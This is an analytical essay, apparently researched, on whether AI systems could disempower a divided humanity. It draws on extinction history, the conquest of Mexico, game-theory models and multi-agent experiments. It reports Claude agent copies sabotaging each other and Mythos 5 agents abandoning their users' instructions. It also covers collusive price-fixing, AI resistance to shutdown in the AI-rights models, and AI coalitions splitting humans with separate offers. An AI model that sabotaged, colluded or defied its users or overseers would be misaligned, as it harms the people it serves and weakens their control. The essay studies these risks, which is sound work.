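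Slow breeding does not fully explain the order in which species died out. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul’s megafauna* modelled how easily various stresses would drive Australian and New Guinean species to extinction, and found that the most vulnerable species had not consistently died out first. Local hunting habits, the animals' behaviour or gaps in the fossil record might explain the mismatch.

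### Where the debate stands

Researchers do not agree on what caused the extinctions. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviewed 360 papers published between 1959 and 2024. Of these, 23 percent attributed the extinctions mainly to people, 23 percent mainly to climate, and 20 percent to a mixture of the two. About a third named no main cause. People were favoured by 36 percent of papers in ecology journals and climate by 17 percent, compared with 15 percent and 31 percent in journals of Ice Age science. Most archaeology papers did not choose between the two.

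Counting papers is a poor way to weigh evidence because it gives a study of one cave as much weight as a study of the world. The review found that global studies overwhelmingly favour people as the cause of the extinctions, as do nearly all island studies, while climate is the more common explanation in studies of Eurasia and the Arctic. Researchers may therefore disagree partly because they study different places.

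Newer work has not settled what caused the extinctions. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) found that people had an overriding effect. *Destructive by nature?* (2025) contrasts that finding with another recent and equally sophisticated study that attributed the extinctions to climate. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* (2026) described the role of environmental change as multifaceted. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) called the South American evidence inconclusive.

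Svenning and colleagues see little evidence that climate had any major effect. Their view deserves weight because it accounts for the timing of extinctions on islands and the bias towards large animals. But they also took part in several of the global and genetic studies that support it, so those studies are not fully independent. People were probably a major cause in most of the world, but it is less certain that they were the only major cause in the north.

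### What the hunters have in common with AI systems

If people were a major cause, the extinctions show that a population can destroy others without a leader, a plan or any wish to do so. Most bands of hunters never met, and neighbouring bands may often have been rivals. A lone hunter was much weaker than a mammoth, so people's advantage came from their groups and weapons, as in Carlsmith's comparison of humans with chimpanzees.

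Rivalry between human bands would not have protected the animals. A band that drove its neighbours off a hunting ground could still hunt there, and a band that spared a mammoth might only have left it for another band to kill. This counts against Wu's hope that rival AI systems would stop one another from exterminating humanity.

Just as the hunters had other food when their prey became scarce, AI systems that no longer needed human workers and customers would lose little if humans declined.

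But the animals could not bargain, because they had nothing to offer hunters except their bodies, whereas humans can offer AI systems money, legal rights and cooperation. Like Carlsmith's chimpanzees, the animals also had no part in creating the stronger side. Herds may have learned to avoid people, but they could not organise a defence by warning distant herds or agreeing on a response.

Humans can also keep records. In the invented example, a count every ten years would show the herd shrinking by almost 10 percent each time, long before it was in danger. But human influence is harder to measure than the size of a herd, and a warning helps only if people can act on it. These differences are good reasons to think humans would do better than mammoths while they still control computers, factories and weapons. The differences would matter less if humans had already handed over that control.

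### African survivors

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on an effective altruism forum, uses the extinctions as a warning about AI but notes that African animals evolved alongside humans and mostly survived. It suggests that people could likewise adapt to AI as both develop, or form partnerships with it as they have with dogs.

Some African animals may have grown warier as human hunting gradually improved. Svenning and colleagues also describe the possibility that earlier human relatives had already driven the most vulnerable African species to extinction, perhaps beginning more than two million years ago. The surviving animals would have been those best able to live with hunters. Diseases that had evolved alongside humans may also have kept human populations in Africa smaller.

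Even if the African animals did adapt, they had hundreds of thousands of years to do it, while AI systems change within months. People can learn much faster than animals evolve, but they would have to learn from early harms before those became irreversible. The African case therefore supports introducing AI slowly more than it supports expecting people to adapt however fast AI is introduced.

Partnership does not guarantee much control either. The aurochs, a wild ox, survives only as domestic cattle, which are numerous but do not control their breeding or slaughter. Humans in that position would be disempowered under the definition used here. The European bison has done better, and its population has grown by more than 16,000 percent since the early 1960s. But it recovered because people came to tolerate and protect it, so its fate still depends on human decisions.

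### The Neanderthal comparison

Neanderthals are a closer comparison because they made tools, hunted in groups and could presumably have negotiated in some way. In an online discussion of AI takeover, one participant listed common reasons to expect peace between humans and AI systems: violence harms both sides, trade can be better than fighting, and no single actor controls the stronger side. The participant argued that all of these had applied to modern humans and Neanderthals. Modern humans had no common leader and probably fought one another, yet the Neanderthals died out, and the participant thought modern humans were largely responsible.

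The other participant replied that the example shows only that a less intelligent population sometimes dies out through competition with a more intelligent one, not that this happens by default unless the stronger population shares the weaker one's values. This participant also doubted that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

One case is enough to show that a stronger population can be dangerous without a leader, but not how often contact between a stronger and a weaker population ends in extinction. A commenter on the forum post tries to add cases by noting that humans are the last of perhaps a dozen human-like species. But several of the species the commenter names, including *Homo habilis*, disappeared long before modern humans existed, so modern humans cannot have displaced them.

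Neanderthals also left descendants, and many people today carry some of their genes. The second participant suggested that merging with AI might similarly be humanity's best hope in the long run. That would preserve something of humanity, but leaving descendants did not let Neanderthals survive as a people in control of their own future.

A critic of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking argues that most species humans encounter end up cooperating with them, avoiding them or escaping their notice. Humans have no reason to exterminate bees, jellyfish or plankton, and the critic thinks AI systems would probably have no reason to exterminate people. The extinction record suggests that averaging over all species is misleading, since hardly any very small animals died out but 46 of the 57 largest plant-eaters did. A species' survival probably depended on how useful it was to hunters and how quickly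 it could replace its losses. Humans use a great deal of land and energy that AI systems might also want, so the human situation may be closer to that of mammoths than plankton.

### Which kind of advantage the hunters had

No band in the invented example had anything like a unilateral DSA. A lone band that killed five animals a year would have no lasting effect on a herd that could grow by as many as 200 a year. The bands also lacked a coordination DSA, because they could not all act together.

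Of Carlsmith's four types, the extinctions most resemble a long-term correlation DSA, in which separate attempts succeed because the weaker party does not recover between them. Each year's hunting is an attempt, and the herd does not recover because it loses 3 percent a year and can grow by only 2 percent. But Carlsmith's definition concerns agents that seek power, and the hunters were seeking food, so strictly the extinctions fit none of the four types and are closer to Critch's stories of competition.

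Whether the hunting was coordinated affects what would have saved the animals. Turning one conspirator might be enough to stop a plot. In the invented example, though, one band that gave up hunting would reduce the yearly loss only from 3 percent to 2.95 percent. For the herd to hold steady, at least 20 of the 60 bands would have to stop hunting, and the other 40 would have to not take the animals those 20 had spared.

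## Whether humanity acts as one side

Comparisons between "the AIs" and "humanity" usually assume that all human power would be on one side. People can organise a common defence, which mammoths could not, but they often don't. In the invented world where humans hold 40 units of power and five AI agents hold 12 each, three agents have 36 units between them and lose to a united humanity. If people holding 3 of the 40 units change sides, the agents win 39 to 37.

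### Whether humanity is an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply the same conditions for agency to groups as to individuals. The group itself must have something like beliefs and goals, and be able to act on its beliefs to achieve its goals. A company can meet these conditions, since it keeps accounts, has a board that sets targets, and employs people who carry out the board's decisions.

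The group's beliefs and goals also have to be reasonably consistent, which voting does not guarantee. Suppose three governments all think they should ban an AI system if and only if it is dangerous and they could enforce the ban.

| Government | Is the system dangerous? | Could a ban be enforced? | Should there be a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
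| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each government is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a ban and rejects the ban. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can always avoid this kind of result. The governments could vote only on the first two questions and let the answers decide the third. That would produce a ban that two of the three oppose, and somebody would have to make those two comply.

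No human institution can make humanity act as one side. The United Nations Security Council can make decisions that bind member states, but any of its five permanent members can block them, and it relies on states for soldiers and money. The General Assembly includes nearly every country, but it can mostly just make recommendations. Institutions have come closer on narrow tasks. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox had a single goal, a shared system for reporting outbreaks, and teams that acted on the reports. It succeeded even though the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals throughout.

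A group counts as one side in a conflict if its members want the same result, can act together to get it and have no better offer from their opponents. This test applies to people as well as AI agents, so humanity could be one side without being one agent. Humanity would probably pass the test if an asteroid were approaching, because an asteroid cannot offer anyone a deal. It might fail in a conflict with AI systems, because they could make separate offers to different governments, companies and individuals.

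### The conquest of Mexico

The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a well-documented case of outsiders recruiting some local groups to fight others. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to the risks of superintelligence, notes that Hernán Cortés allied with discontented subject peoples, but calls his force "a tiny coalition". Only the Spanish part of the coalition was tiny. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and about 900 Spaniards took part in the final siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521. Estimates of their indigenous allies range from tens of thousands to about 200,000. The numbers are uncertain, partly because they come from participants who had reasons to exaggerate, but even with only 50,000 allies, Spaniards would have made up less than 2 percent of the army.

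Cortés's allies had their own reasons to fight. The Totonacs of the Gulf coast resented paying tribute to the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala was still independent, but the Mexica had surrounded it and cut off its supplies of salt and cotton. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first and allied with them only after failing to defeat them. In Texcoco, a partner city of Tenochtitlan, a prince who had lost a struggle for the throne joined Cortés against the rulers who had opposed his claim. More cities changed sides during the siege as a Mexica defeat became likely.

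The Spaniards were divided too. Cortés had sailed from Cuba against the wishes of its governor, who in 1520 sent a larger force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left Tenochtitlan with some of his men, defeated Narváez in a night attack and recruited most of the defeated soldiers. While he was away, his deputy massacred worshippers at a festival. The Mexica rose up and, soon after Cortés returned, drove the Spaniards out of the city with heavy losses. The quarrel gave the Mexica an opportunity, but it also brought Cortés hundreds more soldiers.

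The Mexica then sent envoys to Tlaxcala to propose an alliance against the Spaniards. One Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, favoured accepting, but the other leaders overruled him, and the Spaniards hanged him the following year. In hindsight, the offer looks like the last good chance to stop the conquest, but accepting it would have meant trusting an enemy Tlaxcala had fought for generations in order to fight a few hundred exhausted foreigners. The peoples whom the Spaniards called "Indians" had never thought of themselves as one side.

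The Spaniards treated some allies better than others afterwards. Tlaxcalans testified in the 1560s that Cortés had promised them control of neighbouring towns, a share of the spoils and permanent freedom from tribute. They received much less, but they kept their own council, and the Crown agreed not to assign their labour and tribute to individual Spaniards. Those of Huejotzingo, another early ally, were assigned to Cortés himself. In 1560 its council wrote to the king that the town had helped the Spaniards from the start and that tribute was now ruining it. Epidemics killed allies and enemies alike, and by most estimates the indigenous population of central Mexico fell by more than three quarters within a century.

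Smallpox also helped the Spaniards win by striking Tenochtitlan before the siege, so the conquest is imperfect evidence of what division alone can do. But it helps settle part of a debate among readers of Bostrom about whether the advantage in such conquests belonged to the Spaniards or to the coalition around them. The coalition had the strength to take the city, and the Spaniards ended up ruling because they could draw on more people from overseas and their allies had no plan for acting together afterwards. AI systems might likewise get much of what they need from people, including computers, money and physical labour, by helping those people against human rivals.

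### Why people threatened later may not help

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a similar problem in the present. Artists, actors and writers are already losing work to AI, while people in other occupations expect to lose it later or not at all. Park and Tegmark ask why people in these other occupations do so little for those already affected.

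In the model, a "pro-human movement" that wants to stop AI from replacing people faces an "AI replacement movement". The first has *m* parts and the second has *n*, and each movement divides its strength equally among its parts. They fight a series of battles. The pro-human movement wins the conflict once it is *n* victories ahead, and its opponents win once they are *m* victories ahead. If the opponents are *s* times as strong in total, the odds against the pro-human movement in each battle are *x* = *sm*/*n*, and its chance of winning the whole conflict is

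*q* = (1 − *x*^*m*) / (1 − *x*^(*m*+*n*)),

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *x* is exactly 1. With ten opposing parts, the formula gives these results.

| Opponents' total strength | United | Two parts | Three parts | Five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Twice as strong | 80% | 84% | 79% | 33% |
| Four times as strong | 60% | 39% | 8% | 0.1% |

Park and Tegmark prove in general that unity is best against a strong opponent. A little division helps against a weaker one, because a united movement can lose everything in one battle. This benefit of division seems to be a quirk of the model, since uniting would not usually make a real movement so fragile.

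The second part of the model concerns whether members will unite. Each bears a cost *c* now and, if the movement wins, receives a benefit *b* in every future period. Members discount the future at a rate *r*, so the benefits are worth *b*/(*e*^*r* − 1) today. A member supports unity if the rise in *q*, multiplied by that value, exceeds *c*, and any member can veto it.

Suppose the opponents are four times as strong, and two parts could merge to raise the chance of victory from 39 to 60 percent. Victory brings a benefit of 1 a year, and merging brings a loss of 3. A member who discounts the future at 5 percent a year values the improved chance at about 4.2 and agrees to merge. One who discounts at 10 percent values it at 2.0 and refuses.

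Park and Tegmark call the second member myopic and describe four other reasons to refuse. Naive members underestimate what they will lose. Collaborationists expect to benefit if AI replaces people. Defeatists think the opponent is too strong for uniting to make a difference, and complacent members think it is too weak to require unity. In the example, a member who wrongly believed that the two movements were equally strong would calculate that merging lowers the chance of victory from 96 to 90 percent.

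The result depends heavily on the veto. Because one refusal blocks the merger, a single myopic or naive member can keep the movement divided, whereas real movements can go ahead without some of their supporters. But the veto also removes the free-rider problem Olson described, since no member can benefit from the merger unless every member contributes. Real movements do have free riders, so the model may overstate the difficulty of reaching agreement and understate the difficulty of getting members to contribute.

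Park and Tegmark's examples fit the model but don't really test it, because they chose cases in which division mattered. In 2022 many digital artists thought image generators were overhyped and decided to wait, and within a year the generators had become much better. During the 2023 Hollywood strikes, the actor Justine Bateman thought film studios were wrong to expect to beat AI video companies by adopting AI themselves. If she was right, the studios were fighting their own writers and actors while all of them faced the same competitor. The writers' union held out for almost five months and won significant protections. It may have benefited from its members' expectation that they would have much less bargaining power in three years.

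### Sides that mix humans and AI systems

The AI replacement movement in Park and Tegmark's model consists largely of people, including company leaders, investors and well-paid engineers. More capable AI systems might also be on both sides of future conflicts. Suppose the 40 human units are split evenly between two rival countries, and three of the five AI agents work for the first country and two for the second. The first country then has 56 units and the second has 44, so comparing 40 human units with 60 AI units does not show who would win.

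The war might still leave humans worse off as a group. If the first country wins without losses and the second side's power disappears, the first country's humans have 20 units of power and their AI agents have 36. The human share of all power has fallen from 40 to 36 percent, and these humans have no one left to turn to if their agents stop obeying. Tlaxcala was in a similar position after Tenochtitlan fell. Goldstein's civil war scenario, by contrast, puts humans and AI systems on opposite sides within one state.

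Coalitions that include both humans and AI systems could also protect people. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They compare humans to small states, which can often exert influence through multilateral coalitions even though larger states could defeat them. Humans might not need most of the AI systems to share their values if some found human support useful. In models of self-enforcing coalitions, a weaker member can likewise belong, unless it is too weak to affect the outcome.

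Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider a world in which each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one of them defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of an aligned ruler. If a large number survive, about 10 percent of them will be aligned and can advocate for humans. With 20 independent systems, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is aligned. But if developers trained all 20 in the same way, so that either all are aligned or none are, the chance is only 10 percent. A single aligned system among 20 might also be unable to do much.

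An alliance also requires several AI systems to survive long enough to need allies. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first system eliminates the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second needs to catch up and build a defence. If an attack takes about 6 days, the second system is about 60 days behind and a defence takes about 3 days, almost certainly only one system survives. If an attack takes about 30 days and the second system is only 15 days behind, both almost certainly survive. Surviving systems could still fight long wars, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of such a war. They only tentatively prefer several systems to one.

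### Law that covers both humans and AI systems

Humans might not need to act as one side if the law protected them individually. Barnett has argued that shared law already protects people who are far weaker than everyone else combined. The other eight billion people could take everything from any one person if they joined forces, yet most people keep their homes and savings without being able to defend them. If humans and AI systems lived under the same law, humans might be safe for the same reason, even after AI systems became much more powerful.

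In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes legal freedoms for AI systems that can plan and act independently. He contrasts this with AI control, which tries to stop misaligned systems from gaining independence. He argues that systems without legal freedoms have reason to pretend to be aligned, because whoever controls them may shut down or modify any that reveal other goals.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) give a more detailed version of the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds its system misaligned has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has as good a reason to resist. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides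 attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off would not solve this, because humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to destroy humanity would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which humans supply computing power and an AI system develops a cancer treatment. In a simplified version of the model, a surprise attack earns the attacker 10 and each round of honest trade earns each side 4. Attacking at the start is therefore better than two rounds of trade, which earn 8, but worse than three, which earn 12.

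The number of rounds both sides expect is therefore crucial. Salib and Goldstein think trade could last even if AI systems became better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. Salib's example is a tax lawyer who earns $2,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $1,000 in earnings, but she does better by paying a slower accountant $300. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan objected that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on, and that explaining a task to a human might take an AI system more effort than the work was worth. Salib accepted both points. He also agreed that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would have reason to fight before then.

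Peace is not guaranteed even with many rounds ahead. Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which either side might still attack because it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that humans intend to cooperate. But their model has one human player, and nobody can make that commitment for humanity. One country could grant rights while another confiscated AI systems' property. Salib told Filan that companies might respond to a law granting AI rights by moving to another jurisdiction. AI systems would have to predict how humanity would behave based on the conduct of many governments that disagree.

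Salib and Goldstein also warn that the incentives might fail if AI systems could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves. This is one reason they would not let AI systems reproduce freely. They would also withhold rights to privacy and self-improvement. They think legal rights would make no difference if an AI system were powerful enough to defeat humans with almost no loss to itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares objected to Assadi's proposal on the grounds that AI systems could respect one another's property and not ours, and that objection applies here too. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* points out that humans never recognised the property rights of dodos, and until fairly recently often ignored those of people from other cultures. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts how European states divided Africa in the nineteenth century by negotiating among themselves, with little regard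 for the people who lived there.

Barnett's argument is strongest while human and AI property are hard to separate. If AI systems own shares in human companies, lend money to human borrowers and rely on human courts, a general seizure of human property would destroy much of their own wealth. This reason for restraint would be much weaker if they had their own courts, currency and power plants. Individuals today are also safe partly because the people who run the courts and police are humans with property of their own to protect. Tlaxcala's privileges show that a conqueror's law can benefit a weaker ally, but the Crown decided what Tlaxcala received and could break its promises at little risk.

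### Whether a common threat would unite people

People have united against common threats, particularly when the danger was clear and cooperation required little sacrifice. Nearly every country has joined the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, but relatively few companies made the chemicals that damaged it, and substitutes were available for many uses. Giving up advanced AI could mean giving up large profits and perhaps military strength, so an agreement would be much harder to reach and every member would have more to gain by cheating.

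Wars are a closer comparison because the threat can respond to the people trying to unite against it. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, which Park and Tegmark discuss, Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro and Serbia together defeated the Ottoman Empire. A few weeks after the peace treaty, Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece in a dispute over the land the allies had won. Revolutionary and Napoleonic France faced its first hostile coalition in 1792, and its enemies did not finally defeat it until 1815. Before then, France defeated some of them separately and turned others into allies. Prussia and Austria sent troops to join Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, but within two years both were fighting against him.

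The European powers had time to fail several times before they succeeded. They kept armies and governments that could change sides after a defeat. Humans might not get another chance if, after a failed defence, they lost control of the computers, factories and weapons they would need to try again.

Some people might not want to join a human alliance. Park and Tegmark quote the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said in a talk on AI succession that people should not resist it but "embrace it and prepare for it". Even a few people with such views could matter if they run important companies or laboratories. More people might not want humanity to lose power but still side with an AI system because it protected their country, paid them well or seemed to be the only thing holding back a worse system.

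A sudden, open attack on everyone would probably unite most people, since they would have little to gain by staying out. A slower threat that reached one country or occupation at a time probably wouldn't unite them, at least at first, because those not yet affected could profit from the losses of those who were. An AI coalition that understood this would have good reason to avoid threatening everyone at once and to offer generous terms to the people whose help it needed most.

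## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Governments and companies often fail to act together against a common threat, and AI agents may find it just as hard. Researchers can test this by putting several agents in a game or a shared workplace and recording what they do. Nearly all of these agents run on language models, which are AI systems that learn mainly from text and generate more text.

An agent may help another AI system because it is loyal to AI systems, because the game rewards it for helping, because the researchers instructed it to, or because it would help a person in the same way. To find out which, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as whether the agent believes its partner is a human or a machine. Most experiments on cooperation don't do this, but some recent ones do.

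### Games in which selfishness pays

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on four games in which each player gains by being selfish but all do better if nobody is. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The models played against one another in every combination. When they played only once, they always defected, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length first.

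A player that cooperates in this game loses 1 point, and its partner gains 2. A player that gave its partner's points more than half the weight of its own would therefore cooperate, and none of the models did. But the instructions gave the agents selfish goals, and without those goals the agents might have given their partners' points more weight.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games in four ways. In the first version, agents played the same partner repeatedly. In the second, they met new partners but could see those partners' past behavior. In the third, they could let a mediator choose for them, and in the fourth, they could sign contracts that moved points between players. For example, a contract might require a lone defector to give the other player 1.5 points. The defector would then end up with 1.5 points instead of 3, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

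Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. In theory, repeating the game should also encourage it. If a partner responds to one betrayal by never cooperating again, the traitor gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round, so betrayal lowers the traitor's expected score when the chance of another round is above one half. In practice, repetition produced drastically less cooperation when partners varied. The agents usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices. Cooperation became more common when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models spread.

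These agents seem to cooperate when an arrangement makes it profitable, and the arrangements that worked best had an outside enforcer. The researchers' software made every contract binding. This result supports Olson's view that groups need some way to reward or compel their members. AI agents planning a revolt would have no outside enforcer unless they could build one.

Prompts have a large effect on how much agents cooperate. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku cooperated about 2 percent of the time when researchers gave it a selfish personality, and the other models cooperated even less. With a cooperative personality, GPT-4o cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese. Letting agents talk has mixed effects. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative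 over ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma but helped Llama 4 Maverick keep cooperating.

More capable models are not reliably more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models designed to reason at length became free riders in games where players pay into a common fund. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites further experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

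### Copies that exhaust a shared resource

Copies of one model can also fail to cooperate. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, five copies of a model share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent decides privately every month how much to take, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the rest reasoned badly about long-term consequences.

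Slight overuse can destroy such a resource. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes. If five agents take 10 tonnes each month, they leave 50, which grows back to 100, so they can continue forever. If they each take 12, the lake refills to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second. The agents empty it in the third month, having caught 32 tonnes each.

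GovSim's agents have the same training, but each tries to maximise its own catch, so by Carlsmith's test they are five agents rather than one. Their failures are evidence against assuming that copies will cooperate just because they are copies, but weaker evidence about copies that have the same goal or newer models that plan further ahead.

In a more recent test, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting instructions. Each copy was told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

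The researchers ran 120 four-hour trials with each model. In most trials with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the conflict did not end. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of trials ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out its rivals. Agents that made peace often explained the conflict to a human and asked them to settle it, so better cooperation among AI agents does not have to disadvantage humans.

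In several trials, however, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves. They held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. The agents made and kept this agreement without an outside enforcer or their users' approval. This is a small example of the ability that a coalition would need, in a dispute where the agents had little to lose by giving up.

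### Programs that read other programs

Agents might be able to trust each other without an enforcer if they could read each other's code. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation stable. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read their opponents' code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A tournament the following year gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

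Language models can now write the programs themselves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), pairs of agents wrote programs that received each other's code before play began and could interpret and adapt to it. This makes conditional promises more practical than they were in 2013, but it can also help an agent find an opponent that is easy to exploit.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* tests transparency in a game where one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Players write conditional strategies, and a neutral program carries them out. Two strategies with similar conditions can recognise each other and cooperate. AI systems outside a laboratory would face obstacles that the game avoids by keeping strategies short and guaranteeing that the strategy a player reads is the one in use.

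### Raising prices together

Sellers with equal costs all earn more if they keep prices high, but each can take the others' customers by charging slightly less. Anthropic's researchers put three to eight Claude agents in this position and told them to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, they still colluded by matching the prices on a public list to the penny.

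The incentives alone could explain this. Suppose each item costs a seller 10, and customers buy 100 items a round at any price up to 20. If three sellers all charge 20, each earns about 333 a round. A seller that cut its price to 19 could earn 900 in one round, but if the others then cut their prices to cost, it would earn nothing afterwards. Holding the price at 20 would earn it more after three rounds, a total of 1,000. With eight sellers, each earns only 125 a round, so holding the price takes eight rounds to earn more than a single price cut.

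Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language-model agents in markets with a few sellers reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions could make a large difference to the prices. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about price wars, and found similar behaviour in auctions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the markets between them by specialising in different goods, without communicating.

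*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that research on price collusion began with much simpler programs, which learn by trial and error from only their own past profits. These programs also settle on high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that they can become stuck at high prices permanently, with no communication, shared data or instruction to collude. They have no representation of what an AI system is, so their high prices can't result from favouring other AI systems.

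High prices are therefore poor evidence of solidarity among AI agents. They do show that agents can jointly harm people without being hostile to them, and that blocking private messages may not prevent this harm. A useful test would be to replace some AI sellers with humans. If the agents colluded just as readily with people, profit would be a more likely explanation than solidarity.

### How groups settle on conventions

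AI agents that never discuss a common plan can still develop common habits. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with groups of 24 copies of a model. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its last five games, and the instructions did not mention a wider group.

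With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by about the fifteenth round, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement. In a simpler version with two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 almost always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. Agents that follow this rule can produce a common convention without knowing that there is a group.

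The groups also had preferences that did not show up in single agents. Given a choice between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no experience picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. By their third game, they picked it about 56 percent of the time. Each success made M more likely to succeed again, so groups tended to settle on it. A safety test of only isolated agents with no experience would have missed this bias.

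Ashery and colleagues next added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. It took between 2 and 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The lowest figure, for Llama 3, was one agent in a group of 48. The highest, for Llama 2, was 16 agents out of 24, a majority. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25 percent.

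Critics objected that the models might just be repeating training data about such games, and that parts of the result were trivial. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the study's purpose was to see how language models behave in an established experiment, and cites the group biases and tipping points as findings about their collective behaviour.

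The game rewards agreement on any letter, so no agent has a reason to resist a change once others have made it. A few determined agents might also set off a revolt if each agent's decision to join depended on how many others had joined. But an agent that picks the wrong letter loses 50 points, whereas one that joins a failed revolt could be deleted. The low threshold for Llama 3 therefore suggests that someone could easily change the habits of a group of agents, but it is weak evidence that they could easily start a revolt.

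All four models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Copies of newer models sometimes make the same choices before they have interacted. When Anthropic's researchers started 30 agents simultaneously and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. In another test, each agent was free to make anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

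### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation between models stayed about the same when the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

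Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Three are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.77 | 1.2 independent forecasters | 1.3 |
| People | 0.2 | 2.1 independent forecasters | 5 |

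*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them got only 84.3 percent right, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent.

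Progress in AI may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This measure doesn't count two good models as similar just because both answer correctly. The rate was substantially higher for more accurate models, and for models with the same developer or basic design.

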